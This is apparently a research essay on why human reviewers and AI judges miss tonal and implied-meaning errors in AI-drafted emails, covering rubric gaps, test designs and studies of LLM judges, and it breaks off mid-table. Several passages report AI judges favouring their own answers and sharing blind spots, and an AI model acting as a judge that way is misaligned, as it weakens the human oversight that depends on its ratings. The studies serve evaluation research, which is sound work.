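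Feedback seems to determine which way people's standards shift. Caruso and colleagues describe further sorting experiments in which people became stricter about what counted when they received feedback and more inclusive when they didn't. In more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, removing feedback mostly eliminated the shift towards missing targets but didn't reliably make people more inclusive.

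Reviewers of tone seldom get proper feedback. A reviewer who works alone may therefore start to flag more, or may not change at all. If colleagues keep saying "that's fine, just send it", the reviewer gets feedback only on false alarms and will probably flag less. No experiment has tested this with messages, so it is too early to assume that reviewers miss more tonal errors as those errors become rarer.

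Automation bias seems the most likely to apply. But the radiologists could examine a mammogram separately from the AI's suggestion, whereas a reviewer's draft is both the suggestion and the thing to be examined. For independent evidence, the reviewer has to consult something else, such as the patient's message or the manager's memory of his colleague. The Mass General Brigham oncologists could consult the patient's message, but their edited replies still stayed close to the draft.

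People who label text to train or test models are more like the radiologists if they see a model's proposed label beside each message. A rater might read an email, see "tone: appropriate" already filled in, and agree. A biopsy can later show that a suggestion about a mammogram was wrong, but for tone, the raters' labels are often the standard. If the suggestion sways them, their agreement will look like evidence that the model was right. The simplest protection is to have raters record their own judgement before they see the model's.

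## How to test whether reviewers catch these errors

People who rate AI writing usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria with a score for each. They can report a cold tone only if one of the criteria covers it, and in some published rubrics none does. Without such a criterion, the scores can't show whether a rater missed the tone or had nowhere to record it. A good test of reviewers therefore starts by checking that the rubric has a place to record the errors being tested.

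### What current rubrics leave out

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) print their full rating instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They wanted to know whether their method for removing some of the recognisable AI style from a model's writing made the text worse. A language model and one of the researchers scored texts from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance.

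Under the instructions, fluency means grammatical, coherent and natural prose, and raters should ignore whether a text sounds formal or casual. Relevance covers the topic, the type of text and any explicit instructions in the prompt. Human raters should also ignore "formality, register, or tone" when judging relevance, but the AI judge may count tone if the prompt asked for a particular one. Factual errors don't affect either rating unless the prompt asked for verifiable information.

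By these definitions, the manager's reply to his bereaved colleague is excellent. It reads smoothly, so it gets a 5 for fluency. It responds to her message, and the manager did not ask the AI for warmth, so it should score about as well on relevance. Adding a separate score for factual accuracy would not lower its rating, because nothing in it is false.

Anand and colleagues had good reason to leave tone out of their definitions. They were changing the style on purpose, and a score that depended on style would have counted that change as damage. They measured style with AI-text detectors and discussed examples, but did not score whether the tone suited a reader. The definitions become a problem when a company uses them to check its outgoing mail, because the check will not cover tone.

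*REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025) used a longer list of error types but still left out tone. Three native Russian speakers compared pairs of AI answers to about 1,000 requests, judging them on ten types of error. For factuality, they chose the more truthful answer, for fluency the more natural one, and for relevance the one with less redundant information. The closest criterion to tone was harmfulness, for which they chose the answer that was less harmful or less likely to cause offence. The example of a harmful answer, "You're a hopeless person", is an open insult, much more obvious than a stiff condolence. The raters also chose the better answer overall. Tone could have influenced that choice, but the data would not show that it had.

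### Error schemes with a place for register

Translators have dealt with this problem for longer. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a catalogue of more than 100 types of translation error, and each project selects the ones it needs. According to a 2018 draft on the W3C page *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, a text can be fluent and accurately translated "and still be inappropriate" for its audience. For example, it may be too complex for the high-school students it is meant for, a fault unrelated to translation. Commercial versions of MQM have a category for this. Smartling's *What is MQM* defines "Audience Appropriateness" as covering content that is invalid or inappropriate for the target audience. LILT, another translation company, lists it separately from "Language register", which it files under style.

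In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) applied MQM to news translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. Six professional translators for each language pair highlighted the errors in every passage and gave each one a category and a severity. A major error, which could mislead the reader, normally carried a penalty of five points, and a minor error carried one point. A neutral mark recorded a personal preference and carried no penalty. Reviewers of email could use such a mark for faults they notice but would let pass.

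Register made up only 0.6% of the marked errors in German and 0.4% in English. The definition was narrow, and its example was an inappropriately informal pronoun. German has a formal and an informal word for "you", but English doesn't, so a rater who marked "Thank you for reaching out" at all would probably class it as "awkward" style. The texts were also news articles, which have no particular recipient. The low figures therefore don't show that register errors are rare in letters.

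Giving reviewers a category for an error also doesn't ensure that they agree on when it applies. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used F1 to compare separate rounds of human MQM annotation for the same two language pairs. F1 is 1 when two annotators mark exactly the same errors and 0 when they share none. It was 0.51 when any overlap between the marked words counted. By category, it was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward style and 0.00 for register. Annotators seldom marked register errors, so they had few chances to agree on them. But awkward style was one of the most common categories, so rarity can't explain the poor agreement there.

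Part of the trouble may be that nobody has specified the right register. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *MQM*, give the example of translating from English into Korean, which has many levels of formality. If the client hasn't specified one, reasonable reviewers can disagree. An MQM tutorial, *Preliminary Stage*, therefore has the project manager write down the specifications before anyone judges the translation, or make an educated guess at them if none exist. For an email, the equivalent is a note saying who the recipient is and how well the sender knows her.

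The raters' expertise matters too. Freitag and colleagues had crowdworkers and a separate group of professional translators rate the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6, which is simpler than MQM. They did not have crowdworkers use MQM.

| Average score (0–6) | Best human translation | Best machine translation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, crowdworkers | 5.31 | 5.11 | 0.20 |
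| English to German, professionals | 5.16 | 3.95 | 1.21 |
| Chinese to English, crowdworkers | 5.09 | 5.11 | −0.02 |
| Chinese to English, professionals | 4.34 | 4.03 | 0.31 |

Crowdworkers barely distinguished human from machine translation, while professionals saw a clear difference, especially in German. The professionals rated one German version, a free paraphrase by linguists, above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers rated it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

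*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a similar result from a project covering 11 languages, in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and edited them very little. The crowdworkers may have missed the faults or accepted them. All these translations came from systems that are long out of date, and most of the serious errors in Freitag and colleagues' study concerned meaning. Professional translators may be no better than anyone else at predicting how a bereaved colleague will take a sentence.

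### Writing the test messages

Testing reviewers requires messages whose faults are known in advance. The cleanest way to get them is to write matched pairs, two versions of a message that differ in only one pragmatic feature. One version of the manager's reply might contain "Some of the tables have been corrected" and the other "All of the tables have been corrected". If reviewers object more often to the version with "some", that word must be the reason.

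Researchers can also keep the message the same and change the situation, so that fluency doesn't differ between cases. For example, "Please confirm your return date in writing" is reasonable if an employee hasn't given the date yet, but needless if she already has.

Each reviewer should see only one version, because seeing both side by side would reveal the answer. But a side-by-side view is useful for the people who help prepare the messages. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study by Song and others in which annotators marked errors more consistently when they worked on two translations of the same text at the same time.

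Researchers should next confirm that the fault is real by asking people in the recipient's position. They could recruit office workers who have recently taken bereavement leave, tell them only what the employee knows, and ask what they believe about the tables and how they feel about the sender after reading the message. If most readers of the "some" version think that errors remain and few readers of the "all" version do, the pair is good. The researchers should decide beforehand how large this difference must be, so that they aren't tempted to keep their favourite pairs.

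*JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in AI writing, offers a model for this step. Forty-four people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh read 1,050 AI responses, such as stories and advice. Two of them separately read each response, highlighted anything that seemed wrong, explained why, and rated how serious it was. Each then checked the other's marks, along with errors suggested by two AI models, and the researchers kept an error only if all the human checkers agreed. The error categories include failures of tone and register. In one cultural error, a story set in Indonesia presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

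Requiring everyone to agree on an error excludes faults that only one of two readers can see, and those are probably the faults that reviewers are most likely to miss. A test built only on unanimous errors would therefore make reviewers look better than they are. It would be safer to keep some disputed errors, record what share of recipients objected to each, and report the results for those errors separately.

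Reviewers also need the background, because the text alone can't show whether a request is needless. The researchers should supply the relationship, the earlier messages and the relevant facts in a realistic email thread. The thread should mention that the tables are correct among unrelated details, such as parking arrangements, because a separate note saying "all the tables are now correct" would give away the error. A second group could review the same drafts without the thread. Comparing the two groups would show how many misses come from lack of context, the cause given in the third premise.

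Reviewers also need precise instructions. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied how people label evaluative language (words that carry an attitude). Agreement among annotators stayed low even after a semester of training. One lesson was that guidelines must specify whether implied attitudes count. If a company wants reviewers to flag a message that merely suggests distrust, it has to tell them so.

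### Running the review

The researchers then mix drafts with seeded errors into a larger set of sound ones at a known rate. Each reviewer might get 40 drafts, four of which contain an error. This is closer to ordinary work than a set in which half are faulty, and the rate matters because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. The MQM guidelines, as Freitag and colleagues summarise them, similarly suggest using a set of known errors to check that annotators are competent. In a live office, the software has to hold back the seeded drafts after review so that a real employee doesn't receive a cold letter written for the study.

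The 36 sound messages are as important as the faulty ones because they show how often reviewers report a fault that isn't there. People in the recipient's position need to check these messages too, just as they check the faulty ones, because AI drafts contain faults that nobody planted, and a reviewer who spots one should not be recorded as raising a false alarm.

The reviewer first rates how well each draft suits its recipient, perhaps from 1 to 7, and then decides whether to send, edit or reject it. The rating comes first so that it can reveal pragmatic tolerance. For example, a reviewer might give the faulty draft a 4 and comparable drafts without faults a 6, but send them all.

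The wording and format of the rating should stay the same throughout. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people rate individual AI responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choose between two responses to the same prompt. A person's ratings and choices favored the same response only 60% of the time. The items people disagreed about also differed between the two formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the same items. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have added to the inconsistency. Reviewers should be able to answer a narrower question more consistently, such as "How will this message go down with the person who receives it?"

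Finally, the reviewer marks the words at fault and says what effect they would have. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected the manager's draft because the condolence was too short, and never noticed "some", would be credited with catching the error. Totals can also mislead. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same set of longer summaries and found similar totals, 176 and 154, but they were mostly marking different things. F1 was only 0.34, even when any overlap between the marked words counted as a match. Explaining the effect is useful too, because "she'll think there are still mistakes" shows that the reviewer understood the fault, while "a bit wordy" does not.

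The detailed questions will change how people read. After marking troublesome words in five drafts, a reviewer will start to look for them in the sixth. One group of reviewers should therefore only decide whether to send, edit or reject each draft. If that group catches far fewer errors, the detailed questions are making reviewers more careful than they would be at work.

Scoring whole messages is better than scoring errors per word. MQM's standard formula often scales the penalty to 1,000 words, and *Preliminary Stage* warns that the formula is unsuitable for samples under 250 words. The manager's reply has 25 words, so one minor error would score 40 penalty points per 1,000 words and one major error 200. A single judgement about severity would therefore decide the score.

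### Crossing polish with the type of error

The test so far would show how often reviewers miss pragmatic errors, but not whether fluent prose is the reason. To find that out, researchers have to vary the message's fluency and the type of error independently, so that every combination occurs. One sentence from the manager's reply can illustrate all six combinations.

| | Polished surface | Rough surface |
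|---|---|---|
| No error | All of the tables have been corrected. | All of the tables has been corected. |
| Pragmatic error | Some of the tables have been corrected. | Some of the tables has been corected. |
| Factual error | Only some of the tables have been corrected. | Only some of the tables has been corected. |

The version with "only some" is false because it states what "some" merely suggests. Both versions leave the employee with the same wrong belief, and a reviewer needs the same knowledge to catch either one. The rough versions contain grammar and spelling mistakes that don't change the meaning.

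Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of both types of error when the surface is rough. Three of the possible results with a polished surface are:

| Effect of polish | Factual errors caught | Pragmatic errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Hides all errors equally | 60% | 60% |
| Hides pragmatic errors in particular | 80% | 60% |

If fluency hid all errors equally, companies would have good reason to worry, but that would not explain why reviewers miss a bad tone more often than a wrong figure. Only the last row supports the claim that fluency hides pragmatic errors in particular. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the other. An experiment that planted only pragmatic errors could not distinguish between the last two rows.

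Polished language might even help reviewers notice subtle errors. In *JuICE*, subtle errors of culture and tone made up 36.1% of the errors marked by Bangladeshi readers of Bengali text, compared with 69.7% of those marked by American readers of English text. *JuICE* suggests that obvious language mistakes may have drawn attention away from subtler ones, as typos seemed to in Hsu and Kaiser's studies. But if the AI models made more language mistakes in Bengali, the share of subtle errors would fall even if readers noticed just as many of them. The crossed design would distinguish between these explanations, because it keeps the pragmatic error the same while changing the number of language mistakes.

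The sound messages also need polished and unpolished versions. Suppose polish cuts the hit rate from 60% to 40% and the false alarm rate from 20% to 9%. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.1 in both cases, so reviewers could still tell flawed messages from sound ones about as well, but would be less willing to flag either (a change in criterion). Reviewers may also be stricter about facts than about tone, so the researchers should count false alarms about each separately.

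Tonal errors fit this design badly because changing a message's polish can also change its tone. A few typos can make a cold message seem hurried and human, and business phrases can add both polish and coldness. A test of tone would need people in the recipient's position to read both the polished and the rough version and find them about equally cold. Implicatures and omissions are safer to use, since "some" suggests "not all" whether or not the spelling is right.

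The comparison is also fair only if factual and pragmatic errors are equally hard to catch in rough messages. If reviewers catch 98% of the factual errors in rough messages, polish has to make those errors much harder to notice before the hit rate falls much. An apparent interaction could then come entirely from using easy factual errors. Researchers can run a pilot with rough messages and select errors with similar hit rates, but pilots are imprecise. With 30 reviewers for each error and hit rates around 80%, the margin of error on the difference between two errors' hit rates is about 20 percentage points.

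Equal hit rates can also have different causes. Reviewers might notice a pragmatic error more often than a factual one but report it less often because it seems less serious. If researchers also match the errors for seriousness, they are left with obscure factual errors and glaring pragmatic ones, neither of which is typical of its kind. Even the pair in the table isn't perfectly matched, because "only" draws attention to the limit and probably makes the error easier to notice. An experiment with well-matched errors could show whether polish hides one type more than the other, but its hit rates would be weak evidence about everyday review.

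None of the studies described so far used this design. Atlassian varied how polished the proposals were, but planted only planning flaws and included no sound proposal. Xiao and colleagues compared clumsy translations with misleading ones, but the visitors in their study were trying to understand a stranger, not check a message before sending it.

### How many judgements it takes

Small experiments can easily miss a real effect. Suppose researchers want to tell a hit rate of 60% from one of 80%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. (The 80% chance is the power of the test.) The number of judgements they need in each condition is

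n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.6 and 0.8, n is just over 81, so each condition needs 82 judgements.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, and they rarely are. Ten judgements from one strict reviewer resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies n by

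1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of judgements from each reviewer in a condition and r is how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If each reviewer judges ten faulty messages and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the requirement rises from 82 judgements to 156.

The same problem arises with messages. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians each reviewed the same four faulty drafts, so the study collected 80 judgements but covered only four errors. Adding physicians would have given a better estimate of how often people miss those four errors, but would have revealed very little about other errors. A test of pragmatic errors needs dozens of different situations.

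Detecting an interaction takes still more judgements, because it is a difference between two differences and each of the four hit rates adds uncertainty. If polish lowered the hit rate for pragmatic errors from 80% to 60% and left factual errors at 80%, researchers would need about 142 judgements for each combination of polish level and error type. If polish also lowered the hit rate for factual errors to 70%, the interaction would shrink from 20 to 10 points and they would need about 605.

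With the set of 40 drafts described above, each reviewer could get one faulty draft of each combination. Testing for the larger interaction would then take 142 reviewers and 5,680 reviews, and somewhat more to allow for shared messages. At a minute per draft, the reviews would take about 95 hours, a negligible cost for a large AI company but a noticeable one for a doctoral student. If half of the drafts were faulty, the work would take only about 19 hours, but the queue would be much less realistic.

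### What might help reviewers

A checklist is the easiest remedy. It gives reviewers a reason to look for a fault and a place to report it. None of the studies described here tested one for tone, but there is indirect support from Bohan's study, where students noticed more anomalies when they reread the text specifically to look for them. Checklists have limits, though. MQM annotators had register on their list and still hardly ever agreed about it, and one of Freitag and colleagues' six German raters barely used the "awkward" category. A reviewer can easily tick "Is the tone appropriate?" without thinking. "What has she already told you?" is better because the reviewer has to look at her message to answer it. Each question adds time to the review of every draft, including the sound ones, and people are more likely to rush through a long list.

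A second reader costs more but could catch more errors. Reviewer A from the earlier examples catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound drafts. If a second reader is equally good and the two readers' mistakes are independent, together they would catch 84% of errors and wrongly flag 19% of sound drafts. In 1,000 drafts, 20 of which contain an error, the pair would catch about 17 errors instead of 12, but would wrongly flag 186 sound drafts instead of 98.

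In practice, the gain would be smaller, because two people tend to miss the same difficult errors. If neither knows that the tables are finished, the second reader won't catch an error that depends on knowing it. The best second reader is someone who knows the recipient or at least holds a similar position. Finding such a reader is practical for a template that will go to 5,000 customers but excessive for a note about budget tables.

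The second reader can also be a person who revises error marks made by a machine. Almaghout and colleagues summarise two studies of this in translation. Zouhar and others found that people marked 1.6 errors per passage with AI suggestions and 0.5 without, and Riley and others found that revising automatic marks revealed missed errors and saved up to 12% of the time. Neither result is specific to tone. People could also have marked more errors because they had become readier to object, or because they were accepting the machine's suggestions too easily. Having reviewers record their own judgement first would reduce that risk, but would use some of the time saved.

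The most direct remedy is for the reviewer to write down, before approving a draft, what the recipient will believe and feel after reading it. To do this for "Some of the tables have been corrected", the manager would have to work out what "some" suggests. He might write, "She'll think a few still need fixing," and see the mistake. None of the studies described here tested this either. The nearest evidence comes from Ki and colleagues, whose participants were better at judging translations when they could compare answers based on the original with answers based on the translation. The manager's paraphrase would similarly give him something to compare with what he meant to say.

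Paraphrasing could fail as a test for the same reason that people misjudge their own emails. A manager who knows that the tables are finished may write, "She'll know the tables are done," even if the draft doesn't make that clear. A colleague who hasn't heard about the tables would be less likely to make that mistake, so the manager could show them the draft and ask, "What would you do on Monday if you got this?" At half a minute per draft, paraphrasing adds more than eight hours to a queue of 1,000. It therefore makes most sense for messages where a misunderstanding would hurt, such as condolences, refusals and medical advice.

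## Whether AI judges can catch what reviewers miss

A colleague who can tell how a draft will sound rarely has time to read a thousand drafts. A language model can read them in minutes, and developers already use models as AI judges, which rate or check text in place of a person. But the judge is the same kind of system that wrote "Thank you for reaching out" to a grieving woman, so it may miss the same errors. How serious this problem is depends on how closely a model's ability to judge text is tied to its ability to write it.

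### Judging and writing come apart

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested models on both producing and judging language with the same material. The task most similar to the manager's "some" concerns antipresuppositions. "A sun is shining" sounds wrong because "a" suggests that there may be other suns, and a speaker who knew of only one would have said "the". As with "some" for "all", a weaker word appears where a stronger one was called for. Fourteen models read short German stories and either chose the missing word from two options or judged whether a finished sentence was appropriate.

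Another task used false presuppositions, which are untrue assumptions built into a question, as in "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer challenges the assumption. The researchers took answers that three models had given to German political prompts of this kind and asked the models to judge whether each answer accepted or rejected the assumption. The last task, deductive reasoning, was closer to logic than to tone. Models read a few statements, then either supplied a missing colour in the conclusion or judged whether a complete conclusion followed.

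| Task | Model | Correct when judging | Correct when producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipresuppositions | Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| | GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| | GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |
| False presuppositions (scenarios) | Mistral-7B | 33% | 2% |
| | GPT-4o | 78% | 84% |
| False presuppositions (claims) | GPT-4o | 63% | 38% |
| Deductive reasoning | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 69% |
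| | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

On antipresuppositions, ten of the 14 models were better at judging sentences than at producing them. The gap was widest where the story called for "the". Most models tended to write "a" there, apparently by default, but recognised it as wrong in a finished sentence. This is a good reason to try a model as a checker. If stock openings in emails are similar defaults, a second pass might catch them, even by the model that wrote them.

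But a model can judge better than it writes and still judge badly. Mistral-7B scored 33% on false presuppositions, about what it would get by choosing randomly among the three labels. On deductive reasoning, every model except GPT-5 scored 56% or less on a true-or-false question, where guessing would get about half right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5% there because it almost never gave its verdict in the required format, which would be a problem in any automated check.

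The judge also had an advantage in the false-presupposition task, because Sieker and Zarrieß told it which assumption was false, whereas the models producing answers had to find it themselves. A judge adds very little when it fails on the same items as the writer, and GPT-4o did so even with this advantage. In the set of scenarios, it had answered properly on 97% of the items it judged correctly and on only 3% of those it judged wrongly.

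GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on antipresuppositions, scoring perfectly on production but lower on judgement. So a company can't assume that the model that writes best also checks best. None of the tasks covered a cold tone or implicatures such as "not all".

### Polite words with a hostile meaning

A man arrives late to a barbecue restaurant and blames the traffic. His friend says it is a huge mark of respect for such a busy man to grace the place with his presence. The friend is complaining in courteous words, which linguists call mock politeness. It tests whether an AI judge can recognize the complaint despite the polite wording.

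Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, had six models sort 100 Chinese dialogues into polite, impolite and mock-polite. About 60 came from real sources such as television dramas and interviews, and the rest were simulated. With plain instructions, accuracy ranged from 72% for Qwen-Max to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao, with GPT-5.1 at 81%. Doubao achieved the best result overall, 91%, after the researchers defined the three categories for it, describing mock politeness as a mismatch between form and meaning.

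The models had little trouble recognising open rudeness. Kimi, the only model whose errors the researchers analysed in detail, typically erred by classifying mock politeness as genuine. Without definitions, it did this in 8% to 10% of cases, apparently counting all 100 dialogues. If about a third of the dialogues were mock-polite, Kimi misclassified a quarter or more of those. Definitions made this error less common, but they did not help every model. GPT-5.1 fell to 78% with definitions alone and reached 84% only when it also had examples. With 100 dialogues, differences of three or four points may be due to chance.

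The study has no human baseline, and some of its labels look debatable, such as "mock-polite" for an actor who laughs and agrees to play an ugly character. Mock politeness is also deliberate, so it differs from the accidental coldness of an AI draft. Even so, Kimi's mistake is the one that matters for email. A politeness classifier made the same mistake when it approved Persian replies that broke the custom they were supposed to follow.

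### Right direction, wrong strength

A judge of tone has to predict what readers will infer about the sender. Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, compared such predictions with ratings from 371 people. In one scenario, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen, and Jamie tells the insurance agent it cost either "$500" or "about $500". In another version, Jamie says the same to a friend who is vaguely thinking of buying a bicycle. People rated Jamie from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence, helpfulness and pedantry. They rated Jamie as more competent for saying "$500" rather than "about $500", and the difference was larger when the listener was the insurance agent.

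GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of all ten effects found in people, but matched their strength less closely. Mühlenbernd divided each difference in a model's ratings by the corresponding difference in people's ratings, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect match and 2 means the model reacted twice as strongly. On average, these ratios differed from 1 by 0.39 for GPT-4o mini, 0.54 for Claude and 1.48 for Gemini, whose reactions were often two or three times as strong as people's.

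Asking the model to list plausible reasons for the speaker's wording before rating it cut the error to 0.31 for Claude and 0.85 for Gemini but did not help GPT-4o mini. A worked example that weighed an approximate answer against an exact one raised Gemini's error to 2.09. Both instructions are sensible, and nobody could have told which would increase the error without human ratings for comparison.

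A judge like this would probably be right that "Please confirm your return date in writing" makes the manager seem more distant than "See you Monday". But it might rate a brisk message as icy. If a company flags every draft above a fixed coldness score, a judge that exaggerates will produce many false alarms, so people have to set the threshold.

Models can also match the average reader but miss how much readers differ. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden point on a scale, such as "early winter" for a point between hot and cold, and the other guesses where it is. The best models guessed about as accurately as people, and their average guesses correlated with people's at above 0.9, but people's guesses varied more. A judge that reports only the typical reaction will pass a letter that three in ten bereaved employees would find cold.

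### Experts, crowdworkers and the person being comforted

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an AI judge on something like a condolence. Three experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and three models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another replied. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

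Across 21 qualities, the experts' agreement with one another was typically 0.58. Their agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60, and their agreement with crowdworkers was 0.33. For ratings of this kind, the model was a better substitute for an expert than a crowdworker was.

Gemini's agreement with the experts was highest on qualities with visible markers, such as whether the supporter asked questions (0.86). It fell to 0.17 on whether a reply dismissed the other person's emotions, although pairs of experts reached between 0.35 and 0.51. One reply that experts called dismissive began "Yea, we all wish things were different". A condolence followed immediately by budget tables is arguably dismissive in the same way, and dismissiveness was the quality Gemini judged worst.

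A similar contrast appears in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). Across 300 samples of model behaviour, human and AI ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, which concerns how one party relates to another.

Agreement with experts also doesn't guarantee agreement with recipients. For six of the qualities, the people who had sought support rated the replies themselves, and crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs (0.33) than experts' were (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both just be generous markers, but experts could still be the wrong people to compare an AI judge against.

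### Checking against a stated expectation

AI models are much better at checking a message against an expectation that somebody has written down than at working out for themselves what the situation calls for. The results so far mix these two tasks.

The clearest demonstration is *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026). "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests a less usual method, perhaps jumping in front of it, because a speaker who meant that he braked would have said "stopped." The researchers wrote 188 items on this pattern. For each, the model had to classify a sentence as supporting, contradicting or leaving open a claim such as "The chef did this in an unusual or indirect way."

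| What Gemini Flash-Lite received | Expected answers given |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 0 of 188 |
| An instruction to reason about what a speaker would imply | 41 of 188 (21.8%) |
| The principle itself, with the Larry example | 188 of 188 |

The score of zero is harsh, because "left open" is the right answer on a strictly logical reading, and the researchers took the expected answers from linguistic theory without asking people about these sentences. The 100% is also less impressive than it looks, because the principle more or less dictates the answers. But the jump between the two scores is useful because it shows that the model could apply the rule perfectly but did not until somebody mentioned it.

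General theory helps less than a specific rule. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a summary of Grice's theory into the prompt and asked models 520 multiple-choice questions about what a speaker meant. Accuracy rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model, over the better of two ordinary prompts. GPT-4o scored higher than humans, and the gains were largest for irony. Naming the theory without summarizing it added one to three points in larger models. However, these questions identify the remark that needs interpreting, while a judge given a whole email has to find it.

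Models also have trouble writing the expectations themselves. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria that human experts had derived from the request alone. Some criteria were not stated in the request. For example, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents implies that the answer should avoid jargon. Judges that used the experts' criteria were 27% more accurate than judges that wrote their own, and extra computing time did not close the gap. The gap is probably smaller in everyday work, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, often ones where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-4o's accuracy on a standard test of judges fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used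 criteria it had written itself.

The judge in the Persian study did not have this problem, because the researchers had supplied the expected behaviour. It agreed with them 94% of the time.

The newest models in the tests of pragmatics described here, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and their successors may well infer more without help. But they will still lack any fact they aren't given, so a judge that sees only the manager's draft can't tell that its hint is false, just as a hired rater can't.

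### What AI judges reward

A judge may also respond to things that have little to do with the recipient. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six AI judges with people on two large collections of ratings. Relative to people, the judges gave longer answers lower scores, which is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint that AI judges like long answers. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous models, the judges overvalued bold text and undervalued creative, engaging writing relative to people. These are correlations, and the judges had no instruction to value creativity. But people can favor long answers too, so a company that corrects its judge for a bias it has only read about could push it further from human opinion.

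A greater concern for tone is that AI judges may favor writing that resembles their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. Hiding the names of the models barely helped. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the preference persists even when judges apply specific criteria.

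*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), by contrast, found that self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity, although telling a judge who had produced something still shifted its scores. The judges rated selections instead of prose, which removed each model's characteristic style. The two results are compatible if shared style causes the preference, which *The Judge Is Not Impartial* names as a possibility. If so, email is close to the worst case for AI judges, because a model that habitually opens with "Thank you for reaching out" would be a poor judge of that opening.

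AI judges differ mostly in how much weight they give each attribute of a text. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons but weighted the attributes differently. One version of Google's Gemma, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Seven human raters showed the same pattern in a small sample. Judges should therefore agree more often on a narrow question, such as which of two drafts is warmer, than on which draft is better. That leaves people to decide how much warmth matters in a given letter.

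### Nine judges, two opinions

Since judges are cheap, a company might use several and trust the majority. This works only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

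k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent judges would almost never all fail together. Even their unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. The whole panel did no better than its best member.

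AI judges share errors even when they come from different suppliers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even specialised scoring models, which differ in kind from language models, went wrong in the same places. It lists literal reading and unstated conventions among the possible reasons.

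Reading literally would be the most damaging fault in a judge looking for pragmatic errors. *VakyArth* (2026), a test in four Indian languages, found that when models fail, they tend to fall back on the literal meaning. "Some of the tables have been corrected" is literally true. Nobody has tested a panel of judges on sentences like this one inside real emails, but nine judges could easily all approve it by making the same mistake.

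### Who should do what

The evidence favours giving the judge the narrow job of comparing a draft with expectations that a person has written. For the reply to the employee, the manager might supply these:

| What the manager writes down | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
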